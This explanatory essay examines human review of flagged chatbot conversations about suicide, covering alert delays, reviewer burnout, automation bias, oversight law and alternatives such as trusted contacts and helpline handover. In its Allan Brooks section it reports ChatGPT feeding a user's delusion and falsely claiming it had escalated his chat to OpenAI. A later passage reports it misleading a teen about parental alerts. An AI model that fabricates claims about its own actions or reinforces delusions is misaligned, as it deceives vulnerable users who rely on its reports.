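In a 2009 study, Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues asked 82 patients referred to an Austrian university hospital after a suicide attempt how much time had passed between their first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. Almost half said ten minutes or less. In Houston in 2001, Thomas Simon and colleagues asked 153 young people who had survived a nearly lethal attempt about the time between the decision and the attempt. About a quarter said less than five minutes, and roughly seven in ten said an hour or less.

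These short intervals come from survivors' memories of a terrible day, so they are approximate. A person may also have struggled for months before the final decision, and if they tell a chatbot about it during that time, the software could flag the risk much earlier.

In a 2023 study, Daniel Coppersmith and colleagues had 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts answer questions on their phones for six weeks, sometimes every ten minutes. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent faded faster than the desire to die, which could persist for most of a day.

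Suppose, again for illustration, that these periods last two hours on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. A decision after ten minutes would then reach 92 percent of people while they were still in crisis. One after an hour would reach 61 percent, after three hours 22 percent, and after a day almost nobody.

Even after a reviewer decides to send an alert, the user may still wait for help. OpenAI aims to review possible alerts to trusted contacts in under an hour, and then the contact has to see the message and get in touch. If Hanna had named her sister and the software flagged her chat at one in the morning, her sister might well not see the message until breakfast.

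An alert that arrives a day late is useless as a rescue, but a parent or friend may still badly need to know that the person is at risk. Suicidal crises tend to come back, and most people who survive an attempt don't go on to die by suicide, so there is usually time for treatment and companionship to make a difference. Escalation is therefore easier to justify as a way of getting people into longer-term support than as an emergency service, and companies should be careful not to advertise it as an emergency service.

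### Alerts that arrived late or never

Outside testers have found that OpenAI's parental alerts have become somewhat faster. In November 2025, according to Engadget, Common Sense Media sent messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm, and warnings took between 24 and more than 48 hours to reach the parent's account or did not arrive at all.

Common Sense Media tested the alerts again in 2026. In July and early August, testers sent 990 prompts from the account of a fictional thirteen-year-old, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged in advance to call for crisis resources. The parent received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. Starting in late August, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 450 prompts from a new account. The parent again received two alerts, both within an hour of the relevant prompts.

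A parent doesn't need hundreds of messages about the same child, so two alerts for 541 serious prompts is not as bad as it sounds. Four alerts are far too few to establish a typical delay, but a drop from days to under an hour is what one would expect if OpenAI had improved its review.

The missing alerts on newly linked accounts are more worrying. Testers used those accounts to play four invented teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. A long queue probably doesn't explain the missing alerts, because alerts from the older accounts arrived within the hour during the same testing period. A larger staff therefore probably wouldn't have helped much.

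OpenAI also says in its reply that alerts take about three hours to start after accounts are linked. A mother who becomes worried one evening and persuades her son to link his account would get no alerts for the first three hours, which may be the period she wanted them for.

The alerts that did arrive didn't include the time of the conversation that triggered them, so a parent couldn't tell whether the child had written it ten minutes or three days earlier. Common Sense Media adds that mental health apps made for teenagers have done better in its tests, calling a parent within 15 minutes. A parent is also much less likely to sleep through a phone call than an email. But those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and their users expect to talk about mental health.

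### The review that Allan Brooks was promised

In 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had made a great mathematical discovery, and he believed it for about three weeks. He had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025), and he escaped the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He then told ChatGPT that the episode had to be reported to OpenAI.

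ChatGPT told Brooks that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI," and repeatedly assured him that it had alerted the company's safety teams. These claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole conversation, that ChatGPT has no way to file such a report. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* also reports that when Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team himself, he got several automated messages before he reached a person.

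Brooks was waiting for a review that nobody had started. OpenAI's separate monitoring software could in principle have flagged his chats regardless of what ChatGPT told him, but the company had recently been looking mainly for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, Khaleej Times reports. His case also shows how much reviewer time a long conversation can take. His ran to about a million words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need 67 hours to read it, or more than two weeks at 30 reading hours a week, so any reviewer would have had to rely on a summary or a sample.

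ChatGPT has also made the opposite mistake. In September 2026 it told a tester on a sixteen-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact the parents, although the account was linked to theirs and alerts were on. A sixteen-year-old would probably take this to mean that the parents wouldn't be told, even if the statement is arguably accurate because OpenAI sends the alerts, not ChatGPT. Both errors probably happen because the language model writes plausible sentences about a review process it has no information about. A company could fix this by letting the assistant mention a review only when the review system confirms that one has begun.

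The process for trusted contacts is better in this respect. Before a reviewer looks at the case, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify her contact. But the published steps don't include telling her what the reviewer decided, so she could be left wondering whether her contact knows.

### Help during the wait

A wait does less harm if the assistant keeps helping. While a reviewer considers whether to alert a trusted contact, ChatGPT encourages the user to contact that person directly and suggests ways to start the conversation. The user may do so long before the reviewer has finished. OpenAI also reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39 percent on GPT-5.5 Instant when it had notes on earlier warning signs, though that figure doesn't show how many replies are still unsafe.

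Common Sense Media's clinical reviewers thought much of the advice sound, and the share of replies that involved a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. But for prompts about suicide and self-harm that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88 to 77 percent. About one reply in eight offered no resource, both before and after the launch. The tests came one after the other, so an update to the underlying model, rather than the teen settings, could have caused the changes.

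After the launch, the share of ChatGPT's replies to serious prompts that contained at least one question also fell, from almost all to 13 percent. Before the launch, these questions often checked whether the teenager was safe at that moment. A reviewer can't ask the user anything, so if the assistant doesn't find out whether someone is alone or has already hurt herself, the reviewer has to decide without knowing.

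The people around the user may also do less if they think a professional is watching. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students listening over an intercom heard someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening.

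Bystanders often do help in real emergencies. A 2020 study by Richard Philpot and colleagues of security camera footage from 219 public conflicts in three countries found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and that help was more likely when more people were present. But bystanders in the street can see whether anyone else is acting. A parent can't see OpenAI's reviewers, just as Darley and Latané's students couldn't see the other listeners, so their earlier result is probably the better guide here.

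Common Sense Media has warned that slow or rare alerts may give parents a false sense of safety. A father who has turned on alerts and heard nothing for a month could reasonably conclude that his daughter is fine and skip an awkward conversation he would otherwise have had with her. There is no direct evidence yet on how often this happens. Receiving an alert should make a parent more likely to act, since it makes one named person responsible for the next step.

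### What the work does to reviewers

Most of the evidence that reading distressing text for OpenAI harms people comes from earlier workers whose job was different from reviewing user conversations. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes employees of the contractor Sama who labeled descriptions of abuse, violence and self-harm so that OpenAI could train a filter. One worker had recurring visions of a scene he had read. The work was so traumatic that Sama ended it ahead of schedule.

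In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on one of these teams, described insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and said the job had destroyed his family. He and his team leader, Richard Mathenge, found the counseling poor. Mathenge, who is also quoted by CMSWire, could tell when his staff were "not interested in reporting to work."

These are a few men's accounts of badly paid contract work, and OpenAI's full-time reviewers presumably have better pay and support. Still, a job reading messages from people in despair seems hard under any conditions. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. A later survey of content moderators by Ruth Spence and colleagues found that those who saw disturbing material more often had more psychological distress. Distressed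 moderators may also notice or remember more disturbing material, so exposure may not explain all of that link.

A safety reviewer who reads an adult's chat about suicide has an additional burden. Unlike a moderator, who can at least remove a violent video, the reviewer often can't reply or send help, and may never learn whether the person survived.

Reviewers' exhaustion also harms users, because it leads reviewers to leave or work less carefully. OpenAI hasn't published figures on turnover, but under the queue formula even a little turnover can lengthen the wait considerably. Suppose twenty reviewers together clear 100 cases an hour and receive 90. If one leaves, the average time to a decision doubles from six minutes to twelve. If a second leaves before the company has trained a replacement, capacity falls to 90 and the queue grows without limit.

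The remaining reviewers will then feel pressure to read faster. Ten people who rate answers for Google's AI products told the *Guardian* that they faced tighter and tighter deadlines and feared the product wasn't safe for users, in a passage Casilli quotes in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Raters aren't safety reviewers, but managers of safety reviewers face the same temptation to cut the time per case. Cutting it from five minutes to four raises capacity by a quarter without hiring anyone, and the manager sees the queue clear whether or not the decisions are still good.

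## Automation bias and rubber-stamping among reviewers

A reviewer who gets through cases quickly may be very good at the job or may just be agreeing with the software. The difference matters a lot to users, because the main reason to let a stranger read a user's private chat is that the stranger might notice the software's mistakes.

### Why a reviewer might uphold a bad flag

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion with too little checking, or to miss what the machine did not mark. Psychologists call the first mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission, according to earlier research quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software. A reviewer makes an error of commission if the software marks Hanna's exhausted joke about killing her partner as a threat and he therefore believes she plans to do it. He makes an error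 of omission if the software highlights her sentence about suicide and he overlooks that she stopped taking her medicine three weeks ago.

Unlike a reviewer with automation bias, who believes he has checked the case, a reviewer who is rubber-stamping knows, at least roughly, that he hasn't. He approves the flag because he has a quota to meet, or because the company needs a human signature for legal reasons and nobody asks how he reviewed the case.

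A reviewer who escalates defensively may have read the chat carefully and decided that the flag is probably mistaken, but he passes the case on so that nobody can blame him later. After Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had disagreed about whether to call the police, any reviewer would know that failing to escalate is the mistake that makes the news. There seems to be no study of this among chat reviewers, but doctors do something similar. David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania specialists for a 2005 article, and 93 percent said they practiced defensive medicine, for instance by ordering unnecessary tests. These doctors worked in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, so the share in other specialties is probably lower.

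A company could tell these problems apart by showing reviewers invented chats and varying the software's rating. Reviewers with automation bias would uphold more flags when the rating was high and dismiss more when it was low. Defensive reviewers would escalate anything worrying, whatever the rating. Rubber-stampers would spend the same few seconds on every chat. The right remedy depends on the cause, because training does nothing about a quota, and dropping the quota may do little for a reviewer who trusts the software too much.

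### Radiologists who saw wrong advice

In the best-known recent experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 percent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and very experienced ones 45.5 percent.

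These numbers are startling, but they don't transfer directly to ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers didn't test the radiologists without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 images they would have misjudged on their own.

Experience protected readers more fully in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without AI and 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63 percent of readings with or without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

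Errors of omission can be just as large. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers. Similarly, a reviewer might skim a chat labeled "low priority."

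In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, many of them from medicine. They pooled the few with comparable data and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. This effect is much smaller than in the mammography results and probably a better guide to a typical case. According to Romeo and Conti's (2025) summary of the review in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, experience and confidence in one's own judgment reduce over-reliance, while complex tasks, heavy workloads and time pressure increase it. A reviewer with a long queue and an ambiguous chat faces all three of these risk factors.

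### People who check a language model's judgments

Reading chats is more like labeling text than reading scans. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid 410 people to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people read each excerpt. A majority chose 40 percent of GPT-4's tags when working without help, compared with 81 to 87 percent in other groups that could see GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

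The suggestions also made the model look better than it was. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and mistaken tags, when its output was compared with labels from people who had worked without help. The same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A company that measures its flagging software by how often reviewers agree with it could likewise overstate the software's accuracy, because reviewers may be copying its flags.

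The task was ambiguous and the participants weren't specialists, so some may have accepted a reasonable tag they had overlooked. Trained moderators may do better, though *Power Echoes* (2026), a paper on bias in content moderation, cites research in which human moderators also relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions.

Training did not eliminate automation bias among doctors in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after statistical adjustment.

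Doctors don't always copy a chatbot's assessment, however. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before the consultation. The researchers couldn't distinguish these doctors' notes from those of colleagues who hadn't. This is encouraging about everyday use, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a serious error.

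Newer language models make fewer mistakes than the ones in the 2025 experiments. This helps users directly, but it may also make reviewers less careful, because people check a machine less when it is nearly always right. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that clinicians are then even less able to notice when it fails.

### When real emergencies are rare

If most flags are mistaken, reviewers may get into the habit of dismissing nearly all of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. In research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of an airport-screening game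 spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Haste may be part of the problem. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could go back and correct their last answer. Letting reviewers reopen a case they have just closed would cost a company almost nothing.

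The software also helps, because real cases are far more common among flagged chats than among chats in general. But if only about one flag in a thousand is right, as in the earlier illustration of imminent attempts, a reviewer could go days without seeing a real case. Boredom and habit will probably affect these reviewers too, though the percentages won't carry over, because reading a message is different from spotting a knife in a suitcase.

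### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme case of what looks like rubber-stamping at the American health insurer Cigna. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

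One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work, compared with about 10,000 hours at five minutes each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Two members later sued the company in California over these reviews, according to The Hospitalist.

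If the reporting is right, these doctors signed rejections to meet a legal requirement, not because the algorithm misled them. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. They seldom heard about their mistakes because few patients appealed; Cigna expected only 5 percent to do so. One patient who persisted, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, won before an outside reviewer seven months after his blood test.

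Rubber-stamping a chat could be worse for the user's privacy than the rubber-stamping at Cigna, where doctors didn't read the files. A reviewer who skims Hanna's chat and clicks "uphold" has reduced her privacy without providing a real check.

### What an independent reviewer adds

If 12 percent of flags are right, the earlier illustrative figure for signs of suicidal planning, then 1,000 flags include 120 real cases. An independent reviewer who judges 80 percent of cases correctly upholds 96 of the 120 real cases and 176 of the 880 mistaken flags, so about 35 percent of the upheld cases (96 of 272) are real. The table compares this reviewer with reviewers who copy the software and with a defensive reviewer who upholds 95 percent of real cases and half of the mistaken flags.

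| Reviewer (illustrative) | Real cases upheld | Mistaken flags upheld | Real cases dismissed | Share of upheld cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, correct 80% of the time | 96 | 176 | 24 | 35% |
| Copies the software half the time | 108 | 528 | 12 | 17% |
| Always copies the software | 120 | 880 | 0 | 12% |
| Defensive | 114 | 440 | 6 | 21% |

Each reviewer opens 1,000 private chats, so the loss of privacy is the same in every row, but the benefit varies widely. A reviewer who always copies the software reads all 1,000 chats without changing any decisions.

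A reviewer who copies the flag at least never dismisses someone who is really at risk. If upholding a flag only meant showing the user a crisis line, the company could accept 880 unnecessary messages to avoid missing 24 people, but it could also send those messages automatically, without anyone reading the chats. Human review is worthwhile when a mistaken flag could bring the police to someone's door, but even the independent reviewer in the table isn't accurate enough for that, because he would be wrong about nearly two out of three people he referred. A reviewer who was correct 95 percent of the time would raise the share of real cases among those referred to 72 percent.

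### Ben Green's argument

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues, roughly, that:

1. Governments adopt flawed algorithms on the condition that a person checks the results.
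2. People can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong.
3. So the check doesn't remove the flaws that made it seem necessary.
4. But it reassures the public, and it lets leaders blame the person who did the checking.
5. So human oversight helps to legitimize algorithms that governments perhaps shouldn't use at all.

Much of his evidence concerns the second step. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk-assessment software, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining defendants it recommended releasing. This may be partly because judges get more blame for releasing someone dangerous than for detaining someone harmless.

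A case in Detroit illustrates the fourth step. After police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed sloppy investigators.

One reply is that the second step is too pessimistic. Green himself cites an evaluation of child-welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the software's errors, and he accepts that better design could improve oversight somewhat. He also argues that checking a prediction can be harder than making one, particularly when the algorithm predicts better than its overseer. That may be less true of chats, where the software often errs by missing a joke or a fictional setting that a careful reader would recognize.

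Another reply is that a weak check can still be better than none. In the table, an independent reviewer removes 704 of the 880 mistaken flags. If the alternative were to send all 1,000 cases straight to the police, users would be much better off with the reviewer. Green doesn't propose removing people, though. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should show that the tool suits the decision and that people can actually oversee it, and then get public approval.

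His guidelines don't fit chat safety neatly. He recommends relying on people alone for decisions that need a lot of judgment when the algorithm is untrustworthy. With hundreds of millions of users, that would mean either giving up on detection or having staff read everyone's chats, which would invade privacy far more. But his demand for evidence in advance seems right. A company that cites its "trained reviewers" as a safeguard should be able to say how many mistaken flags they catch.

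### What European law asks of a human check

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. European data protection authorities say that human oversight takes a decision outside this rule only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture," and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's regulator says that the rule still applies if a person has merely "rubberstamped" the result.

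In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, an automated flag on a conversation might count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. This would extend the ruling, because the lender and the credit agency were separate companies.

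A police referral would probably be significant enough to fall under Article 22, and an alert to a parent or a permanent ban might be. A user who suspected rubber-stamping would still have trouble proving it, since only the company knows how long the reviewer spent on the case.

Article 22 gives Hanna little protection if a reviewer reads her chat and dismisses the flag, because no significant decision follows. It may also increase the number of people who read chats, since the obvious way to avoid a solely automated decision is to have a person review the flag.

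The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. For some uses of facial recognition and similar technology, two people must separately confirm a match. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission has proposed postponing them.

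Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't cover a chatbot company's safety review. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the sorting of emergency calls, but not a private company scanning its own users' chats for signs of suicide or violence. A system used by or for the police would be more likely to count as high-risk.

Even where Article 14 applies, requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias is a modest demand. Romeo and Conti cite legal research that finds both the GDPR and the AI Act inadequate for addressing that bias, and the physicians in Pakistan had plenty of warning. Still, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found that a warning about AI errors could reduce the influence of bad advice in simulated diagnosis tasks. A reviewer who has read that seven out of eight flags are mistaken should at least be slower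 to trust the next one.

### Remedies

Green cites experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. A company could do the same by showing reviewers the chat first and the software's rating afterward. Reviewers would still know that each chat in the queue was flagged. Mixing in unflagged chats would fix that, but if those chats were real, reviewers would be reading people's private conversations just to stay alert.

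Some information about the machine's reliability does seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians. Some saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, although the true difference could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. A second opinion on the flag is therefore probably more useful to a reviewer than the software's own confidence estimate, and either is safer to show after the reviewer has written down an independent view.

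Airport X-ray software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags, tells screeners when they have found one, and identifies those who need more training. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this idea on 102 students who searched for a rare letter. Adding test images with feedback helped the students find more of the real targets without more false alarms. But in later experiments, the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled those in the test images.

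Planted chats are better for privacy because the company can invent them. They would need to include slang, understatement and half-serious remarks as well as textbook statements of despair. They should also include obvious software mistakes, such as a flagged horror story. Becker and colleagues concluded that test cases work by making targets seem more common, so a company that planted only emergencies might teach its reviewers to see emergencies where there are none.

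If the company acted only when two independent reviewers agreed, and each was correct 80 percent of the time, they would uphold 77 of the 120 real cases and 35 of the 880 mistaken flags. Real cases would make up 69 percent of upheld flags, up from 35 percent with one reviewer. But the pair would also dismiss 43 people at risk instead of 24, and a second stranger would read 272 of the private chats. In practice, the gain in accuracy would be smaller, because the same ambiguous joke is likely to mislead both reviewers.

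The second reader also must not see the first reader's verdict, or he may copy it. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a moderation system with a related safeguard, in which the model can never form a majority by itself when two reviews are combined. For private chats, a second reader makes the most sense just before a police referral, where a mistake does the most damage and few cases need the extra reading.

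A company could publish how many flags its reviewers dismiss and how many decisions it reverses on appeal. The dismissal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the flags are. In the example, the independent reviewer dismisses 73 percent of flags and the one who copies the software half the time dismisses 36 percent. But excellent reviewers working with much more accurate software could also dismiss 36 percent. To tell which explanation is right, the company would have to give a sample of cases to new reviewers who didn't know the earlier decisions, so another person would read those users' conversations.

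Appeals reveal even less, because people can't challenge a review they never learn about. OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome," which is poor wording because reviewers should be equally ready to reverse it. It gives no reversal rate.

Publishing the figures could still change how reviewers behave. Thomas Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that people show less automation bias when they feel accountable for their own decisions. In safety review, that accountability could easily lead to defensive escalation if managers investigated only missed emergencies. A company that also had to publish its mistaken referrals would have a reason to investigate those too.

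## Ways of getting human help or a human check with less exposure

Even an excellent reviewer has to read Hanna's chat, and under OpenAI's published process he can't reply to her. Other designs let her choose who gets involved, connect her with someone who can reply, or don't require anyone to read the chat.

### Naming a contact in advance

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, launched in May 2026, asks adults for consent before a crisis. Hanna would open her settings and enter the email address of one adult, who gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT warns Hanna that it may notify her contact, and a trained reviewer reads the conversation. If the reviewer agrees that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message that includes nothing from the chat.

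The message withholds the details of the conversation but reveals its subject. In the sample in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the contact learns that the user "discussed suicide." If Hanna had named her sister as her contact, the sister would hear nothing about the partner or the medicine, but she would learn that Hanna had discussed suicide, which may be the hardest thing for Hanna to tell her. The sample adds that the system can misread a conversation, which should encourage a contact to ask before assuming the worst.

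The same help page is unusually clear that a conversation won't go to human review unless the user gets a warning. That promise appears in a description of Trusted Contact, so Hanna can't be sure it also covers reviews of threats against other people. The published steps also don't mention a way to decline the review after the warning, so the review would rely on the consent she gave earlier, when she was calmer.

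In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived an attempt liked the idea of choosing someone while they were thinking clearly, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

It is less clear who enrolls. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen the feature mentioned. When a colleague opened a new account, ChatGPT didn't mention the feature. In voice mode, where the feature doesn't yet work, ChatGPT first replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts, but that is late, because alerts can't start until the contact accepts.

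Suppose 5 percent of users enroll. Of the 1,500 people in every million who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, the feature would cover 75 if they enrolled at the same rate as everyone else, and about 38 if they enrolled at half that rate.

There is reason to fear the lower figure. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden, and that those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to sign up. Signing up means asking a friend to take on a responsibility, which someone who feels like a burden tries to avoid. A user with nobody to ask can't enroll. Trusted Contact therefore suits people who already have support but struggle to ask for it in a crisis, and it does little for the most isolated.

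### Review at the user's request

A company could also wait for the user to ask for human review. Hanna would press a button, select the messages she wanted to show, and get an answer from a person. She could explain a bitter joke that a reviewer might otherwise misread. Allan Brooks wanted something like this when ChatGPT falsely told him it had escalated his conversation.

Review on request would be especially useful when an assistant has restricted its answers to protect the user. Suppose Hanna asks whether stopping her medicine could explain her mood, and the assistant refers her to a crisis line however she phrases the question. She may reasonably think it has misjudged her. OpenAI's April 2026 post describes an appeal process for users who have been banned, but none for users whom ChatGPT has only redirected.

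A reviewer handling such an appeal can't tell whether the redirection was sensible without reading what led up to it, so Hanna would have to show a stranger her chat to correct the assistant's mistake. People with the most private conversations would have the strongest reason not to appeal, so a low number of appeals would be poor evidence that the assistant was rarely wrong.

Asking users whether they are in crisis exposes less than sending their conversations to a human reviewer, so it can come first. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied Koko, an anonymous app on which people posted short descriptions of their troubles for other users to answer. In 2017 its system classified 1,580 users as possibly in crisis and immediately gave them a chance to disagree. About two-thirds accepted the classification,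 281 said it was mistaken, and 264 said they had been writing about someone else.

Some of these corrections were probably untrue. In a follow-up survey, 41 percent of respondents who had denied being in crisis said they had since used a crisis service. An assistant could reasonably accept Hanna's correction and go back to her question about the medicine. It shouldn't accept the same correction from someone seeking dangerous information, because anyone trying to get around a safeguard would say the same thing. A second model could consider the appeal first, and Hanna could then choose whether a person reviews it.

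Review on request does nothing for people who never ask, including those who don't realize that a conversation is going badly.

### Handover to a crisis line or clinician

Several assistants now have crisis-line buttons. ChatGPT offers one-click access to local helplines through a partnership with the directory service ThroughLine, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write in *An update on our mental health work* that Gemini lets a user call, text or chat with a hotline in one touch, and that the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. They also announced $30 million over three years for hotlines, which will need more capacity if the buttons lead more people to contact them.

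Claude shows a banner when a separate detection system picks up signs of distress. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says that users can dismiss the banner and that their choice doesn't affect their account. Besides helplines, the banner can offer a five-minute safety plan from the nonprofit Koko. Users list their warning signs and the things and people that help them, and they can do this while waiting for a counselor.

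In this design, no employee of the AI company needs to read the chat, and the person who hears about the crisis can ask questions. Anthropic doesn't send conversations to helplines or to Koko. eMHIC's *Localized Crisis Helplines Integrated into ChatGPT and Sora* reports that counselors can't access OpenAI accounts and that OpenAI doesn't monitor the helpline conversation. Hanna decides what to repeat and needn't give her name, but she has to start again with a stranger at one in the morning. An assistant could draft a three-sentence summary for her to edit and send herself, which would save some effort without sharing the full chat.

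Helplines have limits too. Hanna may have to wait, and a call can occasionally bring the police. The larger problem is that many people don't use the number. In the Koko trial, only 21.8 percent of users in crisis said they were "very likely" to try the services they had just seen.

Jaroszewski and colleagues tested a simple way to encourage people to use crisis services. Koko had randomly assigned users to two versions of its app. Everyone flagged as in crisis saw the helplines, but users of one version who weren't very likely to call also saw a menu of common reasons for not calling. Someone who feared that the police would come could tap that reason and read that this happens in fewer than one in a hundred cases. About half a day later, use of crisis services was 23 percent higher in the group with the menu.

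Only 41 percent of participants answered the follow-up, and they reported their own behavior, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. One of the researchers had co-founded Koko. But the users were in real distress, so this is better evidence than most surveys about hypothetical chatbots.

A service can hand users over more directly by keeping a clinical team on call. Crisis Now describes how Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues developed, handles a high-risk chat. The chatbot keeps talking to the user, a flashing button offers direct contact with 988, the Crisis Text Line or 911, and a member of the care team calls or texts to assess the person. This is quicker than waiting for Hanna to call, and the team member can find out whether she is safe. But the team needs her phone number and some idea of what she wrote, and if her partner is beside her when the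 phone rings, the call could put her in danger.

Some evidence suggests that outreach helps. *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings* followed 6,131 people on Spring Health, a mental health platform, whose screening answers had shown suicidal thoughts. Staff tried to reach them within 24 hours. Those they reached were about 30 percent less likely to have the thoughts recur over six months. However, the comparison was not randomized, and people who answered the phone may have been readier for help. Participants had also joined a mental health service, and a counselor's call is less surprising from such a service than from a chatbot company.

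### Better replies with no human reader

An assistant that responds well may leave less for a reviewer to do. OpenAI tries to improve ChatGPT's responses with safety summaries, which are notes that ChatGPT uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user mentioned suicide on Monday and asked on Thursday how much of her old medicine was left in her system, a note about Monday's conversation could lead ChatGPT to treat the question with more care.

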